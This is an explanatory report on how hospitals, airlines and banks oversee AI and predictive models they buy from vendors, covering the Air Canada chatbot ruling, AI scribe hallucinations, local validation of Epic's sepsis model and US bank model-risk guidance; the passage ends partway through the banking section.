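# How firms oversee AI systems they did not build

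## What a firm has to oversee when the AI system is someone else's

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. They buy a finished product, subscribe to one over the internet, or switch on a feature in software they already have. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 British businesses conducted in early 2025 for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 71% of firms using AI to process or write text had bought it ready-made, 9% had paid an outside company to develop it, and 14% had developed or adapted something themselves. A company that builds an AI system or sells it under its own name is a provider. An organisation that uses the system in its own work, under its own authority, is a deployer. A hospital, bank or airline that is only a deployer has to supervise a system whose inner workings belong to another company,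 and its own patients or customers turn to it when things go wrong.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy excluded completed trips, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with that rule. Moffatt relied on the answer to book and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada did not give a refund, although an employee conceded by email that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

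Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

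Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software its chatbot used, and Rivers's decision names no developer or vendor. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, reports that an airline spokesperson later said the chatbot predated generative AI. The case is therefore weak evidence about modern AI, and it does not show that the airline bought the system from someone else. It matters because Rivers could decide it without knowing what kind of software the chatbot used or who built it. If there had been an outside developer, Air Canada might have tried to bring that company into the case, and the developer would probably have blamed the airline for training the chatbot badly. Lawyers who spoke to the magazine considered it unsettled whether a developer owes any duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract.

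### One purchased system, from developer to patient

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press on a scribe that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the scribe. Error rates from that time are a poor guide to its current quality, but the division of knowledge and control among health systems, Nabla and OpenAI is typical of purchased AI.

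OpenAI developed and trained Whisper, so it could examine the training data and test results and retrain the model. It also knew of weaknesses, and its published guidance warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Whisper sometimes invented text that nobody had spoken. In one recording, it produced the name of a medication that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics". A developer cannot easily see where its model is used, and users downloaded one version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in one month.

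Nabla, the product vendor, trained the model further on medical language and built it into a product for clinics. Nabla also controlled the product's design. The tool erased the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons", and that choice had large consequences for everyone downstream. Nabla said it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem.

The hospital, as the deployer, knows its patients, its specialties and the pace of its clinics, and it receives the complaints. It can decide whether to buy the scribe, which departments use it, how much time clinicians get to check its output, and when to stop using it. It normally cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data.

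The clinician heard the conversation, so they are better placed than anyone else in the chain to notice an invented sentence. Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." With the recording gone, clinicians could check the note only against their memory.

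The patient, at the far end of the supply chain, bears the consequences of a wrong note and may never read it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who can obtain redress in AI supply chains, argues that people cannot effectively challenge a decision without adequately understanding the reasoning behind it. When a product depends on another company's proprietary model, that explanation may not be available outside that company. About the only control a patient has is whether to consent. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with outside vendors.

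The same division appears beyond medicine. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine online platforms, data protection and financial services, and conclude that no one in the chain fully understands how the whole system works. Developers know their models' failure modes but not the eventual uses. The firms that adapt a model for a particular market are often smaller and less technically capable, yet their changes shape the setting where harm occurs. The organisation that finally uses the system understands that use best, but may not know about limitations that others earlier in the chain have already found.

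### The deployer's three tasks

A deployer has three jobs that its provider cannot do for it. One is to keep people meaningfully involved, which means giving them enough knowledge, time and authority to change what happens. A clinician who has to approve a note before the next patient walks in has the authority to change it but may not have the time.

Another purpose of oversight is to detect unintended consequences, meaning harm that nobody designed and that a person handling one case at a time may be unable to see. Whisper also generates captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology access programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that these readers cannot tell which words the software has made up. Their complaints will not reveal the fault, so someone else has to look for it. Unfairness between groups can be just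 as hard to spot, since each decision may look reasonable until somebody compares a few thousand of them.

The firm also has to assign decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to make, approve, overturn or stop a given kind of decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist may override the tool's finding for one patient. A governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead may suspend it for the conditions where it is failing, and reports the fault to the vendor. A hospital that has not settled who holds each of these powers will discover the gap during an incident. The paper also examines a hiring system that had two designated overseers, each of whom could easily assume the other was responsible.

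### What counts as human oversight

Twenty researchers wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, partly because laws had begun to require human oversight without specifying what it involves. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. The work is often spread across several people, departments or organisations. Oversight is more effective the more it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

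That final element makes the definition stricter than it looks, because a firm cannot meet it with a name on an organisation chart or a reviewer who never catches anything. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the second, the person catches individual wrong outputs. At the highest, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires the overseer to correct bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged.

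Oversight can sit at different distances from the individual decision, and Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use three established terms for this:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person takes part in each decision. Software proposes patients for a clinical trial, for instance, and a researcher confirms every selection.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Software processes routine reports of side effects and passes the ones it cannot handle to staff.
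- **Human-in-command:** people set the system's objectives and keep final authority over it, including when it runs autonomously. In a large operation they exercise this mostly by reviewing results in aggregate and changing the rules.

Each arrangement has a drawback. Approving every decision is slow, and in an emergency the delay can do harm. Monitoring scales better, which is why Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend it for lower-risk systems, but it requires people to watch for rare failures, which decades of research on automation have found they do badly. Reviewing decisions in aggregate can reveal a pattern that no single case would, but only after the system has treated many people the same way. Most firms that deploy a consequential system will need more than one arrangement. AI agents, which plan their own steps and carry them out through other software, make the choice harder because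 they can act faster than anyone could approve their actions.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects an output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, someone studies performance over weeks and then recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital that buys an AI system can staff the real-time oversight itself, but much of the systemic oversight requires access to the model, which the vendor controls. The hospital can still change how it uses the system or press the vendor through the contract.

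### When the person in charge changes nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It affects diligent and capable people too. When a system is usually right, its users come to see checking as wasted effort, and errors in a fluent draft are hard to notice. Employers can make the problem worse. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Over the years, people who rely on the system also become worse at judging its output, because they rarely do the task themselves.

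Oversight is nominal when the person formally in charge lacks the knowledge, time or authority to change the outcome. The fault lies in the arrangement, so even an alert and sceptical employee can be a nominal overseer if the evidence is missing or a manager will not accept disagreement with the software. Some scholars call this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures that began elsewhere, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

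It is hard to tell from survey answers whether checking is real or nominal. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking of what it produced, and 67% called it significant. But in follow-up interviews, checking was usually left to whoever had used the tool, and only a few firms had a set procedure. One large company said that it used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks and that "There is no oversight required." Written rules don't always make up for weak checking. In the British government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 17% of businesses using AI had no policy on it, and even among large businesses only 56% had a formal written one.

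When Ontario bought AI scribes for its doctors, the province's purchasing agency assessed 20 products and found some incorrect medical information in the output of every one, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity*. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, criticised how the buyers chose among them. Accuracy carried relatively little weight in the scoring, and nobody required doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes (CP24, 2026). Spence's recommendations include validating the vendors' own test results and adding a control that requires users to attest that they have reviewed each note (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*).

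Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian healthcare, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit described products from 2024, that the industry had long known about their errors, and that "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes." The test results are old, as he says, but the auditor's complaint was that the buyers had assumed this review happened without requiring anyone to confirm it. Her remedy, a compulsory tick-box, proves only that a doctor clicked it, and a hurried doctor will click it without reading the note. To learn whether the review works, a deployer would have to test it, for example by comparing a sample of approved notes with recordings of the appointments, which requires the vendor to keep the audio.

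### What the deployer cannot reach

Even a deployer that does all this well has only partial information. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using a system may never learn of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not know that they have created the risk. Some risks also arise only when components from different companies interact, so they first appear in live use. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, a 2023 paper by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, introduced the term "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as firms' limited view of the chain beyond the companies they contract with. A hospital, for example, can question its scribe vendor but has much less claim on the developer whose model the vendor used.

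Updates are a separate problem because a test before purchase covers only the version tested. With ordinary software, a customer can often return to the last version that worked. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that current AI systems do not allow this and tend to degrade silently where conventional software would visibly break. The firm may notice a change only through its effects on the people the firm serves.

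Reed and colleagues propose that regulators divide responsibility along the supply chain according to what each party knew and could have prevented, while keeping the regulated firm that uses the system primarily responsible. But the provider controls the code, the training data and the timing of updates. Air Canada's employee could tell Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A hospital that catches its AI scribe inventing a drug can correct that one note and report the fault. The vendor, or the developer that supplies the vendor, then decides whether to change the model, and the hospital's doctors keep signing the notes in the meantime.

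## Hospitals and the Epic sepsis alert: testing a purchased model on local patients

A hospital that cannot inspect or retrain a model it has bought can still test how well the model works on its own patients, both before and during use. This is called local validation. Several hospitals have done it with the Epic Sepsis Model, which Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in healthcare. The results have varied between hospitals and, within a single health system, with the definition of sepsis.

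### How a score becomes an alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors can usually confirm sepsis afterwards, but they often cannot tell whether a patient has it while it is developing.

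Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, in which hospital staff enter notes, orders and test results. Its sepsis model, first released in 2018, runs inside that software. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the information on each patient to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, although a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the score reaches a threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Each health system chooses its own threshold, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will develop sepsis but also interrupts staff with more alerts about patients who will not.

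Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a penalised logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Every hospital received the same weights.

By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the company's sepsis model. Hospitals had good reason to want a sepsis alert, since international guidelines strongly recommend screening inpatients for sepsis and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle it. Electronic sepsis alerts were already common, and Epic's was easy to adopt because 56% of American hospitals and health systems already used its records software.

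Nobody outside Epic and its customers had checked the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan, who carried out what they described as the first independent validation, complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic rejected the charge of secrecy. In the Fierce Healthcare article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said that administrators could see the full formula on their own systems and that customers could read the model's accuracy figures on a company website. To compare those figures with its own results, a customer still had to test the model itself.

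### What Michigan found in 2021

The Michigan researchers reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations, or 7%. The researchers compared the model's scores with what later happened to each patient and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

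The Michigan researchers' main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's documents and earlier work with other health systems gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

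Michigan had set its alert threshold at 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that setting the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 83% of the patients without sepsis (its specificity). Applied to 1,000 hospitalisations with a 7% sepsis rate, those percentages give the following numbers:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
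| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would receive alerts about 181 patients, of whom 23 would have sepsis, so about 13% of the alerts would be right. The study's own figure was 12%, because the exact sepsis rate was a little under 7%. The model would miss 47 of the 70 cases. Michigan also reported that 95% of patients without an alert were free of sepsis, only slightly more than the figure of about 93% for all patients.

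Even the correct alerts often came too late to add much. The model flagged 843 sepsis cases in the full data, but clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of them. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, the model produced 181 alerts and might have helped about five patients. False alarms on this scale cause alert fatigue, in which staff come to dismiss even correct alerts, the opposite of automation bias.

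Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two sets of figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict what doctors are about to do, and doctors sometimes miss sepsis. Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

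Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the tool. It said a threshold as low as Michigan's suited a rapid response team trying to check as many patients as it could, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more sepsis cases than Michigan's, which already missed 67%. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUROC, because the AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds.

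A later study of version 1 suggests that the vendor and Michigan could both have been reporting honestly, but on different patients. The study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In very sick people, sepsis may be hard to tell apart from their other conditions.

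Another study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one health system switched on alerts from version 1. Dutta and colleagues treat this before-and-after comparison with caution. The study's researchers identified sepsis patients by billing codes, and a hospital running a sepsis campaign may start diagnosing milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alert saves nobody.

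### Version 2 and local training

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, and lets each health system train the model on its own records. Dutta and colleagues describe this process at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The health system's staff matched each input to the equivalent entry in their records and then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, work that model providers usually do themselves.

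Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using data from just after each system introduced it. All four had first trained the model on local patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Version 1, which ran on the same patients with its scores hidden, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold.

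To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Sepsis rate in the encounters tested | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
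| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores in the fourth column strongly support local validation, because each hospital still needed its own threshold after local training. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown the shortfall. Emory's staff would have received more alerts than they needed to reach the same 60% target if the hospital had used Michigan's threshold of 14.

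Wong and colleagues suggest that the model recognises sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long stay. Michigan and Oregon, where the AUROC was lower, contributed only large specialist centres with complicated patients. In the first hour, version 2 also gives no reliable score without a complete blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory would therefore get no useful warning for many of its patients, even if the model's AUROC there was high.

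Most alerts were still wrong. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as in 2021, although the new model detected 60% of cases, up from a third with the old one. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

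Clinicians in the study could see the alerts, which is a weakness of any test of a live system. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which then count towards the definition of sepsis and make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so a large distortion is less likely. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether version 2 saves lives.

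Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the sepsis model averaged an AUROC of 0.65. Scores across Epic's tools ranged from 0.62 for predicting missed appointments to 0.79 for spotting deteriorating patients. The pooled results for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell below the range that Epic had given as plausible.

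Epic answered that most of these studies concerned its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system validation of the current one. It also said it already advises customers to validate and customise the model locally. The objection is fair for version 2, because the Northwell search ended in August 2025, before Wong and colleagues published. But the older results were still relevant to the organisations using version 1, which by Epic's count numbered more than 100 that month, compared with 95 on version 2.

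### Results depend on what counts as sepsis

Mass General Brigham tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. From March to August 2024, the model scored patients in 198,494 encounters, and the health record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. This method, called a silent test, prevents alerts from influencing the outcome and lets a hospital abandon the tool afterwards without disrupting anyone's work.

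Dutta and colleagues then judged the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which Epic also uses to train version 2. The federal government uses SEP-1 to measure hospital quality, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event for public-health surveillance.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at a balanced threshold |
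|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model's AUROC is highest under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, yet fewer than 7% of the patients it flags meet that definition. AUROC does not depend on how common a condition is, but the share of correct alerts does, and SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 for a tool whose alerts are wrong more than nine times in ten. The buyer has to ask which definition was used to calculate a figure and whether it matches the hospital's purpose. For example, a hospital that wants to improve its federal quality scores needs the SEP-1 results.

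The balanced threshold for Sepsis-3 was a score of 9, which caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. The model performed worse in units with sicker patients. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half the alerts were right. They also looked for drift, a decline in performance as patients or conditions change, and found none, but the study period was less than six months, which is a short time in which to detect it.

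The method of counting can change a model's measured performance as much as the definition does. Tuttle and colleagues silently tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital network around Boston. They first counted the usual one result per hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

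That method ignores any false alarms that a sepsis patient set off earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm. So the researchers counted again, checking every hour whether the latest scores correctly predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also counted individual scores and got much higher AUROCs, mostly between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within the next few hours. Both groups tested locally trained models and used somewhat different methods, so the Tufts figure may be unusually low. Still, the second way of counting is closer to what nurses experience, because they get alerts one at a time.

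### Who sets the threshold, silences alerts or withdraws the tool

Epic recommends a score of 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, but each health system chooses its own threshold. That choice determines how many missed cases the hospital will accept to reduce interruptions to its staff. A single threshold also works differently for different patients, which a hospital-wide average does not show. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but wrongly flagged about a third of patients in that age group who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it produced hardly any false alarms but caught only 35% of cases. Results for different racial groups were broadly similar.

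Bedside clinicians decide how to respond to each alert, and many hospitals let them mute further alerts for a patient once they judge one to be false. The hospital sets how long the alerts stay muted. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing alerts because an eight-hour pause after each one sharply reduced the total number, although it did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after an alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm first, and the pause can then cover the hours when a warning would be useful. How much this matters depends on how staff responded to the first alert. A doctor who dismissed it may badly need a second warning, but a nurse who examined the patient and kept watch may not. A hospital can find out which response is more common by reviewing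 muted alerts for patients who later developed sepsis.

More senior people decide whether to keep the tool. In a 2024 national survey, US health department officials asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating their predictive models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% named a committee dedicated to such models, 60% department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one, and a quarter named four. Shared responsibility brings in more expertise, but it can leave the same gap as in the hiring system with two overseers. The survey did not cover who may change a threshold or switch a model off, and a committee that evaluates a tool may not have the power to stop its use.

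Hospitals find it harder to switch off the alerts once staff rely on them, and harder still if staff have lost some of their own skill at spotting sepsis. All four health systems in the 2026 validation were already using version 1 when version 2 arrived. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they replaced one version with the next. Mass General Brigham and Tufts tested the tool before any clinician saw a score, so they could still easily turn it down.

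### Which hospitals test what they buy

An editorial published with the Michigan study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to check such models, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. It also warned that hospitals might find more complex models impossible to validate. Hospitals have still been able to validate version 2, because testers need the scores and a record of what happened to the patients, but don't need to understand the decision trees that produced the scores. The work does require people who can extract and analyse the data, and most of the hospitals that published these tests were large or academic.

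Hospitals buy many models besides the Epic sepsis alert. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that in 2025, 70% of American hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks, the category that includes sepsis alerts. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the company that supplied their health record system.

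The most recent detailed figures on testing come from the 2024 survey. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals with predictive AI in their records system, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data and 74% had tested some for bias. Fewer had tested most or all of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy and 57% for bias. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the same survey but also included hospitals that used models outside the records system. In that larger group, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 53% for bias, while 33% did not consistently test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor models after launch.

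The biggest gap in testing is between chain hospitals and independent ones. Chang and colleagues report that 76% of chain hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figures for bias were 62% and 31%. Rural hospitals and those with fewer than 100 beds also tested less than urban and larger ones.

These numbers probably overstate how much real checking hospitals do. About half of the hospitals responded, and they reported on their own practices without being asked how thorough their tests were. A hospital could also count a test that used data from elsewhere in its health system. The model's performance varied among the nine hospitals in the study of version 1, even though they all belonged to one network, so a model can perform well on average across a network but poorly at one of its hospitals.

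Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, an article on 2026 interviews with 25 health system executives, shows that people use the word "evaluate" loosely. Some 92% of the executives said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before deploying them, but only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing them. Some relied on small pilots or compared the output with human work, and some found testing difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform, as Epic's sepsis model is. The executives named money, time and a shortage of specialists among the main obstacles to adopting AI.

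The American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, makes a similar point in *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026), a letter to the federal health department. It says that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff or money to govern AI and keep measuring its performance. It wants standards that would make vendors responsible for testing their products after sale and telling users the results. Hospitals have an interest in moving that cost to vendors, but the survey supports their claim about small hospitals. Hospitals would still need local testing, because Epic could measure version 2 accurately at three health systems and still not know which threshold suits a fourth.

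### The voluntary guidance

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025), which sets standards for American healthcare organisations, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-founded non-profit. They aimed to bring good practice on AI to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations. In guidance they later issued, they tell hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool, whether it can be validated locally and how they looked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. They also say each hospital should decide who is responsible for monitoring a tool once it is in use.

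*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, also recommends that hospitals test on local data, audit regularly for bias and ask for a model card, a short document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. It recommends adding AI incidents to existing safety reports and sharing them, confidentially and without patients' names, with independent bodies. A small hospital that cannot run its own study might then learn that an alert had failed at a similar hospital.

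Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the guidance as voluntary and non-binding. Banks, by contrast, answer to supervisors for how they check the models they buy. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that in 2026 the Coalition published more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a certificate for hospitals that can show they have the right governance, safeguards and monitoring. Hospitals that already have data staff and committees are best placed to earn it.

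The guidance allows hospitals that can't monitor a model themselves to contract the work out, including to the company that supplies their health records system. A small hospital that uses Epic could therefore pay Epic to monitor Epic's own sepsis model. That may be better than no monitoring, and Epic knows the software best. But in 2021 Epic's performance figures for the model were well above Michigan's, largely because the two disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began. A hospital that signs such a contract would need to choose the definition of sepsis itself and have its own clinicians review a sample of the cases the model missed.

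## Banks: rules for checking models bought from vendors

American banks have had official guidance on checking their models since 2011, including the ones they buy. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold against losses and which payments look like fraud. The process for checking them, called model risk management, is probably the most developed any industry has for overseeing models a firm did not write. A bank that follows it decides in advance who tests a purchased model, who can reject it and how bad its results must get before someone has to act.

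### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how much different investments would lose value together in a crisis, and too few people inside the banks were independent enough to question the results.

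On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They wanted banks to focus their effort on the models that matter most. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. The agencies say they drew on supervisory experience and industry comments, but they give no figures on how often checking models has prevented a loss.

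SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A credit score fits the definition, but spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only applies fixed rules do not. Model risk is the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using a model. SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general, so the new definition applies less clearly to customer harm that costs the bank nothing.

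### How a bank checks a model

The routine starts with an inventory, a record of the models a bank is using or developing. It should hold enough information for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. For example, two models from different vendors may use the same credit bureau's data, so an error in that data could distort both.

The bank then judges each model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output, which the bank can often measure, for instance by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgment. A model that helps a bank manage its financial risks or meet a regulatory requirement ranks above one that picks customers for a marketing email. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

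Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A simple formula that prices $10 billion of mortgages can need more scrutiny than a neural network that sorts incoming post. Even an accurate model can be risky if staff use it for a purpose it was not designed for.

Validation checks whether a model works as expected and identifies its limits. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need leads them to use a model before validating it, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies advise them to tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

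Validators review a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for the intended use. With a complicated model, they may learn more by measuring which inputs drive its output or by comparing it with another model. They also compare the model's predictions with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Hospitals did something similar when they validated Epic's sepsis model locally.

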